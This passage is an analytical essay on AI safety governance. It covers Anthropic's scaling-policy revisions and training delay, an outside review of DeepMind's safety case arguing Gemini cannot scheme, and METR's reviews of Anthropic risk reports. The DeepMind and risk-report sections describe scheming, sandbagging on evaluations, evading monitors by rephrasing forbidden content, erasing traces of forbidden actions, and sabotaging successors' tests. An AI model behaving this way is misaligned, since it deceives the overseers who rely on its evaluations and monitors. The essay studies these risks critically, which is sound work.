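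Another limitation was that the threshold concerns weapons, but the trial measured only plans. A person with a good plan still has to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work, and nobody can ethically run a trial in which novices go that far. Part of the answer was therefore unverifiable, however much Anthropic spent on testing. Its other tests were also inconclusive. Opus 4 outperformed earlier models in some areas of biology knowledge and in using tools for biological tasks, but its results on weapons-specific knowledge were mixed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that the company wasn't claiming to know the model was risky, only that it was close enough that they couldn't rule out the risk.

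Anthropic still had to rule out some dangers. It kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 because it was satisfied that the smaller model fell short of the ASL-3 threshold. For Opus 4, it had to rule out the next threshold up, substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, because ASL-3 safeguards would not have been enough for such a model. A developer can respond to doubt with stronger safeguards only if it has them ready, and without them the only option under the old policy was to pause.

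The safeguards included classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations and block those about making weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders who found ways past them, and tightened the security around the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. Eight days before the release, it had narrowed the range of attackers that security had to stop. Under ASL-3, the security hadn't had to stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and version 2.2 extended that exception to all sophisticated insiders. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the feared harm requires many people to have an unguarded model, and a prompt that defeats the safeguards is more likely to give them one than theft is. This reasoning is plausible, but a company that writes its own standard can lower it just before having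 to meet it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the change was made to correct the standard or to make it easier to meet.

### OpenAI's precautionary rating of ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI faced a similar decision two months later. Under its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. When OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025, it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this, but was treating it as High as a precaution. It released the system with automated monitoring of conversations and other safeguards. OpenAI described the precaution as its own choice, whereas Anthropic's policy required precautions once the company could not rule out the danger.

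In both cases, missing evidence led to safeguards rather than refusal. This is reasonable because claims about safeguards are much easier to test than claims about weapons. Nobody can let novices build a pathogen to see whether the model helps, but a company can pay hundreds of people to attack its classifiers and count how many get through. The payment cap on the invoice agent has the same advantage.

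Tests of safeguards are never finished, though, because attackers keep learning. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic expects to keep meeting its standard for known biological weapons but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who adapt. These safeguards also address only misuse by customers. For example, a classifier that blocks questions about viruses doesn't stop a model from undermining its developer's research.

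### The research threshold becomes hard to rule out

By early 2026 Anthropic was also having trouble ruling out AI R&D-4. On 10 February it said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 the same day.

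By the reasoning of May 2025, a threshold should be treated as crossed when nobody can confidently rule it out. Anthropic followed this reasoning only in part. It wrote a document that contained much of what an affirmative case would, but maintained that the model was below the threshold and that no such case was required. Two weeks later, on 24 February, version 3.0 of the policy removed both AI R&D-4 and the affirmative case.

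### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, and the main changes concern what happens when safety evidence or safeguards are missing.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause, unless a rival at the same threshold lacks equivalent safeguards | No general duty to pause |
| Automated AI research | Affirmative case once a model can do an entry-level researcher's work | Recommendation that every developer make a "strong argument" for safety, at a higher threshold |
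| Theft of weights by states | Protection required at a later safety level | Recommendation to the industry |
| Known biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Safeguards at least as strong, whatever rivals do |
| Published plans and assessments | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Roadmap of safety goals, and risk reports every three to six months |

Anthropic thus kept the assurance-based standard as a recommendation for the whole industry. Under the recommendations, a developer whose models could sabotage its work would have to make a strong argument that they won't, and a developer whose models dramatically speed up AI research would have to show that even a malicious chief executive couldn't use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it will try to bring about these standards through example, research and lobbying, but it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

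Anthropic still promises to delay its own work in two situations. In the first, it has built a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, while its own protection is weaker than theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Under version 3.0, if it lacks that evidence about other companies' models, it does not have to delay. This reverses the default in version 2.2, under which missing evidence about Anthropic's own model led to stronger safeguards and possibly a pause.

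The new documents replace some of the lost discipline with public disclosure. In a risk report, Anthropic must assess the overall danger from its models, including those it uses only internally if they add significant risk, and explain why the benefits justify it. The roadmap sets goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but not binding. One was to build an internal method that finds ways past its biological-weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met this goal in October, almost three months early, after a comparison with reward programmes it had run between April and September. The goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have failed to meet it, unlike the old policy's highest safety levels, which Anthropic never clearly defined. However, Anthropic itself judged whether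 it had succeeded.

Four smaller revisions followed between April and July. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic could still pause in other circumstances, and by version 3.4 Anthropic had written that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new kinds of biological weapons. A model now reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps only hundreds.

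The threshold for automated research changed most. Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. This could have meant doubling either progress or each researcher's productivity, and version 3.1 specified progress. The difference is large. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubled progress means it grows 81-fold.

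Since July, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. It also crosses if overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, AI plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and further acceleration looks likely. The word "plausibly" makes the test more cautious, because Anthropic doesn't have to prove what caused the speed-up. But the acceleration test isn't met if AI tools make research dramatically faster while other factors slow it enough to keep the total rate constant. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Repeated changes to the definition also make it hard to apply a duty to rule out the danger.

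### Would pausing alone make the world safer?

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is competition. It argues that if it paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. This argument concerns marginal risk, meaning how much Anthropic's models change the total risk given that rivals' models exist anyway. The old policy addressed absolute risk, the chance that Anthropic's own models cause a catastrophe.

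Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are each building a dangerous model. Over some period, Anthropic's model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each rival's model has a 4% chance. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.96, or 9.7%. If Anthropic pauses, the change in that risk depends on how its rivals react.

| Situation | Risk from each rival | Total risk |
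|---|---|---|
| Nobody pauses | 4% | 9.7% |
| Anthropic pauses, rivals carry on as before | 4% | 7.8% |
| Anthropic pauses, rivals become less careful | 6% | 11.6% |
| Anthropic pauses, rivals become more careful | 3% | 5.9% |
| All three continue and cut their own risk to 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

A rival's recklessness doesn't by itself justify Anthropic continuing. If its rivals behave the same either way, a pause by Anthropic removes almost two percentage points of risk, nearly all of its own absolute risk. The argument for continuing works only if a pause would make the rivals more dangerous. In this example, each rival's risk would have to rise from 4% to about 5%.

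There are reasons to expect a change in either direction. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and that this makes those firms more interested in the practice. If this influence depends on Anthropic staying in the race, a pause would weaken it. But Amodei also says it works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, so a delay would not necessarily end it. The critic Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that a company at the front also draws others into racing towards superintelligence. On that view, a pause could make rivals slower and safer. Williams and Freund think a pause would also have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted governments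 to act.

A different calculation favours Anthropic more strongly. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), supposes an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic develops the technology quickly and 60% if anyone else does. The companies' risks shouldn't be added together, because only the first company to succeed matters. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of being first, the risk is ⅓ × 20% + ⅔ × 40%, or 33%. If it drops out, the risk is 40%. Continuing carries less risk whatever Anthropic's chance of being first, as long as it really is safer than its rivals and its presence doesn't make them hurry. If the rivals would take more time without it, and their risk fell below 33%, dropping out would be better.

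The right calculation depends on the danger. Loss of control over a superintelligence might depend on whoever builds one first. But a terrorist seeking biological weapons can choose the least protected model on the market, so Anthropic's safeguards achieve little if rivals offer equally capable models without them. If Anthropic considered only marginal risk, it could drop its safeguards in that situation. Yet it promises to maintain them whatever anyone else does, and the safeguards it turned into recommendations are the ones it finds hardest to provide. Effort and feasibility explain which safeguards it promises and which it only recommends at least as well as marginal risk does. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, stresses how much effort ASL-3 took and claims, in a post that Williams and Freund summarise, that nobody can currently achieve the highest level of security against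 theft.

All these estimates also depend on facts about rivals that Anthropic can't see. Its claim to be the more careful company is an untested safety claim, and every rival can make the same claim and calculation. If three companies each find their own contribution small, the total will stay at 9.7%.

Comparing marginal risks can show which option is less dangerous, but not whether any option is acceptable. A 33% risk is lower than a 40% risk but still thousands of times above the limits that Wasil and colleagues proposed for catastrophic harms. Version 3.0 partly addresses this problem. Anthropic must admit when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if their marginal risk is small. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Normally, the chief executive and one other officer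 decide.

### Do strict triggers reward silence?

The other main argument for the change is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have required very expensive safeguards or a pause. Withholding the declaration could have misled the public about the risk.

The record gives this argument some support. Anthropic said it was unsure about Opus 4 when the ASL-3 safeguards were ready and saying so placed little burden on it. At the AI R&D-4 threshold, where doubt would have required it to make a demanding argument, it kept finding that its models fell just short, even as it admitted that this finding was becoming subjective. The pattern is only suggestive, because one would expect the same findings if the models really did fall short.

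Since the change, Anthropic has at least been willing to announce that it is near a threshold. In early November 2026, its filing for a stock market listing stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had studied Anthropic's internal data. Cotra's personal reading of METR's findings, given in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), is that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by July. A weaker trigger may have made Anthropic more candid, but disagreement remains about whether it has crossed a threshold. The filing is imperfect evidence of candor, because a company about to sell shares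 has a legal reason to list its risks.

Anthropic could also have addressed the conflict of interest by letting somebody else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. The Nimrod project team had likewise judged its own safety case, and the ministry responded with an independent authority rather than a softer rule. Anthropic accepts that outside bodies should eventually decide which developers' arguments are adequate. For now, it has to obtain an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model above the research threshold and omits so much that readers of the public version couldn't judge its conclusions. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic is meanwhile "grading its own homework". They accept that few organisations could do such reviews, but think a promise to hire outside reviewers would have helped to create more.

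### How GovAI's researchers and other critics judged the change

Williams and Freund at first viewed version 3.0 rather negatively but became more positive. They think that without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because admitting the danger in a risk report and releasing the model anyway will not cause the same outcry as breaking a promise. But they had never thought a pause likely, and the exception had always made the promise conditional. They compare three courses. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate its marginal risk. They prefer the third course, which was to drop the promise openly and publish more about its reasoning.

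Their comparison omits a fourth option, in which Anthropic could have kept a narrower promise, such as a fixed delay of some weeks whenever it couldn't rule out a threshold or provide the safeguards, with an outside body to confirm the facts. A limited delay would burden a developer much less than an indefinite pause, so the developer would have less reason to avoid triggering it. Williams and Freund suggest other unconditional promises, including minimum spending on the roadmap's goals and board approval for the release of very capable models.

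Karnofsky acknowledges that the retreat from implied promises to pause is the biggest change in version 3.0. The word "implied" is contested. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund agree that the company let people believe the promise was binding, and that some people now have less reason to trust its new promises. They also worry that other developers will weaken their own policies without publishing anything extra in return. They argue that if the real problem is that no company can realistically act alone, Anthropic should have been lobbying harder for regulation. Karnofsky didn't think sufficient regulation looked likely.

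### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided that the next generation required better alignment and security than the company had at the time. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" given that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

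Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had also paused some model launches and would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research into more capable ones. The CEO's essay outlined legislation that would bind all developers.

The delay restores the old policy's order, in which adequate safeguards came before training. It applies before the model exists, so it also covers dangers that arise inside the company before any release. It is also evidence against the strongest form of the argument from competition, because Anthropic acted alone and without waiting for proof that its rivals were equally careful. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% that day, though other news may have contributed.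 A company can apparently withstand a six-week delay, but it is unclear whether it could withstand a year-long one. Amodei still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The forecaster Eli Lifland doubts that the delay gains much time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) describes his group's model, in which the median postponement of dangerous capabilities is two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would do more, putting off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming period of rapid progress. These estimates measure only lost time, whereas Amodei's stated aim was to protect the model's weights better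 and improve its alignment. A six-week delay could be worthwhile even if it did not postpone dangerous capabilities at all, provided the safeguards were better by the end.

Outsiders can do little to check that. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished training one set of models and would have spent those weeks on their later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. The outside evaluators who now have roughly the same access as an Anthropic employee might also be able to tell. In September, after earlier temporary slowdowns at Anthropic, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler had told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. The same criticism applies here.

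The announcement doesn't bring back the affirmative case or a general duty to pause. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The company therefore bears a burden of proof again, but it also sets the standard of proof and decides whether it has met it. This was largely true under the old policy too, but when Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, anyone could compare the release with a threshold and a list of required safeguards that the company had already published.

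## Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro and its outside review

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (May 2025), Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. They also released their tests for others to use.

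Eleven months later, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) published an outside assessment, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They found serious gaps but also called the safety case unusually open about its structure and weak points.

### Why inability is easier to argue than good intentions

A developer can argue that a model cannot cause harm, that controls around the model would stop it, or that the model would not cause harm even if it could. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, call these inability, control and trustworthiness arguments. Tests support inability arguments most directly, because a tester can set a task and see whether the model fails. Good intentions are much harder to observe, since a model that hides its aims can behave well while people are watching. Phuong and colleagues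 avoided this problem by claiming that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned" (had the wrong aims).

As the reviewers reconstruct it, the argument runs as follows:

1. Ordinary oversight stops a company's employees from causing severe harm, unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do.
2. The company will oversee the model at least as closely as it oversees people, so a scheming model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans.
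3. The model would also need basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows what it is and how people are using it, and can act on that knowledge.
4. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks these abilities.
5. It therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

If harm requires both stealth and awareness, the developer only has to show that the model lacks one of them. Suppose the tests leave a 10% chance that the model has each ability. If these chances are independent, the chance that it has both is only 1%. But the same cause could make both sets of tests unreliable. If the remaining doubt is that the model deliberately did badly on all of them, the chance that it has both abilities could be as high as 10%.

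### Sixteen tests and a four-month life

Phuong and colleagues used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. One stealth test required the model to alter or delete the traces of a forbidden action. Another required it to phrase forbidden content so that an automated monitor missed it. DeepMind concluded that Gemini did worse than people on the stealth tasks. However, in a separate test, models sabotaged a person's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

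In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the model could finish its task only if it noticed that it had to change a configuration file. The other two involved a broken tool and information in log files. Gemini failed enough of the tests that DeepMind concluded it lacked basic awareness.

The DeepMind team expected the safety case to hold for the near future but stated many caveats. The tests might be too hard or too specific to predict sabotage of real code and research. The human comparison groups were small, and the team called its pass marks "somewhat arbitrary". Gemini might have done better with better software around it, or it might have recognised the tests. The team also had doubts about oversight, because a model works faster than people and can write more code than anyone can review carefully, and a company under commercial pressure might supervise it less closely than it supervises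 its staff.

An argument that a model is safe because it can't scheme expires as developers make models more capable. A company that sells AI agents wants them to detect when a setting is blocking their work, which nine of the awareness tests measured. Planning and inferring what other people know are useful both for serving customers and for deceiving them. An argument based on the model's good intentions would not expire this way, since greater ability doesn't by itself make a well-intentioned model scheme.

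DeepMind limited its safety case to Gemini's immediate successors within four months, a period that ended well before the review appeared. The reviewers objected that the limit was informal and did not depend on any measured ability. They wanted the safety case to state what behaviour would make it stop applying, because a successor could gain the missing abilities in two months.

### Assurance 2.0 and a defeater at work

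Six reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months on the safety case, about four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the reviewers started and could comment on a draft. Otherwise, the reviewers worked from public documents, with less help from the developer than METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0 and worked with Robin Bloomfield, one of the method's two inventors. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets the goal of "indefeasible" confidence. Assessors reach it when they have searched thoroughly for doubts, dealt with every one they identified, and are left with no credible doubt that would change the conclusion. Minor doubts may remain if someone has examined and consciously accepted them.

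The method calls for deductive steps, in which the smaller claims together guarantee the larger one, to make doubts easier to find. It also distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence for a claim is too weak, but leaves open whether the claim is true.

The possibility that Gemini failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, is an undercutting defeater. Let c be the claim that the model lacks an ability, and e the evidence that it failed the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much more likely e is if c is true than if it is false, and give this measure:

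(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The measure is close to 1 for strong evidence and close to 0 for evidence that would be about equally likely whether or not the claim is true. Suppose a model without the ability fails the tests 95% of the time, and a capable model that tries its best fails 10% of the time. The measure is then 0.81. If half of capable models would fail on purpose, a capable model fails 55% of the time and the measure drops to 0.27, so failing the tests is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability. Nobody has shown that Gemini failed tests on purpose.

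DeepMind acknowledged this doubt, but according to the reviewers it used no technique to counter it. The problem is worst for the awareness tests. A model needs some awareness to fail them deliberately, so a model that lacks awareness and one that is hiding it would both be expected to fail.

The reviewers considered their own numbers too subjective to publish. They judged the tests to be moderate evidence that Gemini doesn't reliably show the abilities on these tasks, and weak evidence that it lacks them in real use. They counted the eleven awareness tests as about three because nine of them measure the same thing.

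### Severe harm without stealth

Better tests would not have fixed the premise about ordinary oversight. DeepMind's diagram cited "threat modelling and examples" as support, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph, which they describe as an intuitive analogy. They then looked for counterexamples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and it lost over $460 million. In both cases, a bad change that nobody was hiding got past the ordinary checks and reached a system where it could do great damage.

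Whether these incidents refute the premise depends on what "severe harm" means, and the safety case doesn't define it. Another DeepMind paper refers to incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society. The CrowdStrike outage may well fall short of that. The reviewers defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The CrowdStrike outage meets that definition, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half the $1 billion threshold.

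Both cases were also accidents, whereas a scheming model would have to get a deliberate fault past the people checking its work. Those people also miss honest mistakes, so the model would only have to make the fault look like one. That probably takes less stealth than the most skilled humans have.

The premise about situational awareness had better support, though not as much as DeepMind suggested. The safety case cited two sources as evidence of an expert consensus that a misaligned model needs at least basic awareness to cause severe harm. One supports the view that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but doesn't specify how much. The other also describes failures that require no awareness, such as a model that learns the wrong goal in training and pursues it openly.

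The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind was calling the language model alone safe, or the model together with its tools, memory and monitors. They wrote their own description of the system with eleven components, and the tests had covered only one of them, the language model. The other components can supply abilities that the model lacks. Instructions may include where it is running, memory can build up knowledge over many sessions, and software that links its actions can combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence.

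The deployment setting was just as unclear. DeepMind said the case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by DeepMind alone or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, including those who maintain Android and Chrome. A mistake in one of those products could affect billions of people.

### Evidence about the product and about the organisation

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that an existing safety case fails to justify its conclusion. They differ from the Risk Cases that Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases after the Nimrod accident. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected Risk Cases.

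In two of the counter-cases, the reviewers criticise DeepMind's reliance on tests and on human oversight. In the third, they argue that tests of a model can't replace evidence about the organisation that runs it. Test results describe one version of a model at one time. Somebody has to make sure the test software works and staff use the version that passed, and somebody needs the authority to stop a release when the results are bad. The reviewers say the aviation, car, nuclear power and medical device industries never rely on product tests alone.

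AI companies have another reason to look at the organisation, because they use their models to write software. A scheming model could weaken the tests or monitors that will be used on its successor. The damage might not show until months later, when the successor passes a test it should have failed. Even an aligned model could contribute to the problem if engineers come to trust its code and stop reading it closely.

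Feakins and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the history of safety engineering. They criticise a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute for implying that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for weak systems. They think more capable systems have a greater need for a safe organisation around them. They want developers to log each hazard and what they did about it, from the start of development. For biological weapons, a developer might record that it couldn't remove all dangerous material from the training data, that it trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and that it added further training because refusals sometimes fail. A named person would then decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

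People can still get such records wrong or ignore them, as they did with the Nimrod. Evidence about an organisation is therefore most useful when outsiders can check it against what staff do. In DeepMind's case, they would look at who reviews the model's code, how long reviewers take and how often they reject it.

### If every gap counts as failure

The gaps in DeepMind's case differ in kind, and so do the remedies:

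| Gap | Status | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| What "severe harm" means | Undefined, so nobody can settle the main claim | State a limit |
| How the company oversees the model | Undisclosed, if records exist | Give reviewers access |
| Whether Gemini has the abilities when it has tools and memory | Untested | Test the whole system |
| Whether ordinary oversight prevents severe harm | Refuted, if a loss of $1 billion is severe | Replace the premise |
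| Whether Gemini failed tests on purpose | Untested, and perhaps unverifiable from behaviour alone | Try to draw out hidden abilities and examine the model's internals |

Under a strict rule, any one of these gaps would be enough to reject the case. The reviewers say that a completed safety case should contain no unresolved defeaters, and that a case with any can't support a decision to deploy. Google would then have had to keep Gemini 2.5 Pro out of internal use until it had a better argument. Other developers would face the same result, since the reviewers think the shortcomings reflect the state of the whole field.

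It is unclear whether DeepMind used the safety case to decide anything. The document that accompanied Gemini's release cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework calls its approach to this kind of risk exploratory. The reviewers held the case to the standard for a real deployment decision, but as research it deserves credit for listing so many open questions.

A strict numerical standard would be even harder to meet. In a 2025 study, Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of an argument that a model was too weak to help with cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. An assessor needed 99.3% confidence in each component to be 95% confident in the conclusion, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion falls to 70%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could reach such high confidence when the components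 involve predictions, though separate lines of argument for the same claim could help.

A strict rule could also discourage honesty, because a developer has a reason to admit fewer doubts if each one counts against it. The review lists 20 defeaters in the logic of DeepMind's case, and DeepMind had raised ten of them itself. *Defeater Cards* (2026) asks safety teams to record why they dismissed a doubt, so that reviewers can check the reasoning. DeepMind named its doubts, but according to the reviewers it neither estimated the risks nor explained why they were acceptable. A regulator could treat an unexplained dismissal as a failure without penalising the developer for disclosing the doubt.

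### If a gap only narrows the permitted use

Several of the reviewers' recommendations would limit the safety case without rejecting it. They suggest that DeepMind restrict its claim to scheming, specify the environment and oversight it assumes, and treat the case as invalid wherever that oversight is missing.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* offers a general form for such claims when developers can't list every hazard in advance. The developer claims only that a system is safe for certain tasks, in a stated context and under stated controls. When testers discover a new hazard, the developer explains its cause, adds a safeguard and measures whether the remaining risk is below a limit. Monitoring during use shows when the developer has to repeat the process. This approach limits what an undiscovered hazard can affect, but it doesn't prove that the list of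 hazards is complete.

A narrow permission for Gemini 2.5 Pro might have let DeepMind's staff use the model for four months to draft code that a person would then check. The model would have had no access to systems that send updates to customers, or to the software that monitors and tests other models. The CrowdStrike example would mostly not apply, because Gemini could not have sent an update to millions of computers. The doubt about deliberate failure would remain, but a model that had fooled its testers could have done less damage. Google would have lost much of the benefit of an agent that works alone.

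Narrowing still requires a description of the system, because nobody can restrict "internal deployment" without saying what it covers. It also turns part of the inability argument into a control argument, since safety now depends on whether the restrictions hold. Evidence about the organisation therefore matters more. The reviewers expect employees to grant agents wider permissions and skip approval steps when they are in a hurry. Yet *A Structured Approach* found that at most a tenth of the 112 studies it surveyed linked safety claims to monitoring and management decisions during use.

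Even a narrow task may have no answer that anyone can check. *A Structured Approach* describes a trial in which an AI system replaced one of two officials who score bids for government contracts. No official list of correct scores exists, so the researchers compared the pairing of a person and the AI system with the original pairing of two people. On 200 artificial bids, the person and the AI system gave inconsistent assessments 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two people. The researchers concluded that the new arrangement was no worse.

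The difference is less than half a bid, so the trial can't show that the AI system improved anything. Consistency is also a limited measure of correctness, since two assessors can agree on a bad score. The comparison may still be good enough for a task where a person stays involved and losing bidders can complain.

DeepMind's argument about oversight relied on the natural comparison between a scheming model and a human employee. But an employee who wants to sabotage a company usually acts alone, whereas thousands of copies of a model may share the same fault and act on it in the same week.

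## Anthropic's risk reports: conclusions accepted, evidence found inadequate

In May 2026, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's first risk report under the new policy. In that report, from February, Anthropic claimed that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with the claim but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

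### A staff survey with a blank answer

Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its employees used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get answers to such surveys that are as accurate as the respondents believe.

Even a unanimous survey can miss dissent if the sample is small. If 20 randomly chosen employees all say the model can't do their job, up to 14% of the staff could still disagree, by the same calculation that gives an upper bound on the failure rate from a record with no failures. The dissenters might also be the people to listen to, since a model will probably automate some kinds of research before others.

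Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a "no". One missing answer would barely matter among a thousand, but in a small survey where a single "yes" would be important, it could have been that "yes". IronFleet's build tool had the same kind of flaw, since it passed programs when the prover had crashed.

METR's other main criticism was that Anthropic's argument addressed full automation, although AI could greatly speed up research before it replaced every researcher, and that could contribute to the same catastrophe. METR recommended larger surveys with better questions, and other evidence that would reveal a trend earlier.

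METR had more information than the public did. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists an internal review of the report and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for faster research. From its earlier review of the sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, METR also had a version containing five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one.

### When silence is evidence

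METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests indicated that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one.

The tests are positive evidence, since somebody looked for the ability and didn't find it. The lack of public reports resembles incident-based evaluation, but it is still evidence, and its weight depends on how likely a report would have been if the claim were false. A reader might start with a 10% chance that the model can automate some field. The lack of reports lowers that chance to about 0.6% if such an ability would have become public with 95% probability, but only to 9.5% if it would have become public with 5% probability.

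For most fields, the first case is closer to the truth. Many customers had the model and a strong financial reason to try automating their research, and a breakthrough of that size would be hard to hide. The lack of reports is weaker evidence about AI research, because the people best placed to automate it work at AI companies, which keep much of their research secret. It would be weaker still as evidence that the model doesn't sabotage its developer's work, since successful sabotage leaves nothing to report. METR's reasoning is therefore sound for the claim about automating research, but reviewers can't apply it to every other claim.

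It also came too late to guide the release. METR could cite months of public use only because Anthropic had already put the model on sale. A regulator deciding in February would have had only the survey and whatever tests existed then, and the claim would have failed under an assurance-based standard. In practice, the poor grade led to corrections, which METR expected Anthropic to make in the public report, but it did not affect whether customers could use Opus 4.6.

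A developer can also keep a model for its own staff, which leaves no public use to learn from. That had happened by the time of the next risk report.

### The August argument and its first claim

Anthropic published that report on 14 August 2026. It covered models up to 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an internal model called "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Model 2 appeared more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic did not plan to release it.

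One section deals with misalignment in high-stakes settings. The fear is that a model with wide access to an organisation's systems tampers with them and makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues against this in eight claims:

| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get round oversight unnoticed | Unlikely |
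| 2 | Misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Expected harm is low |
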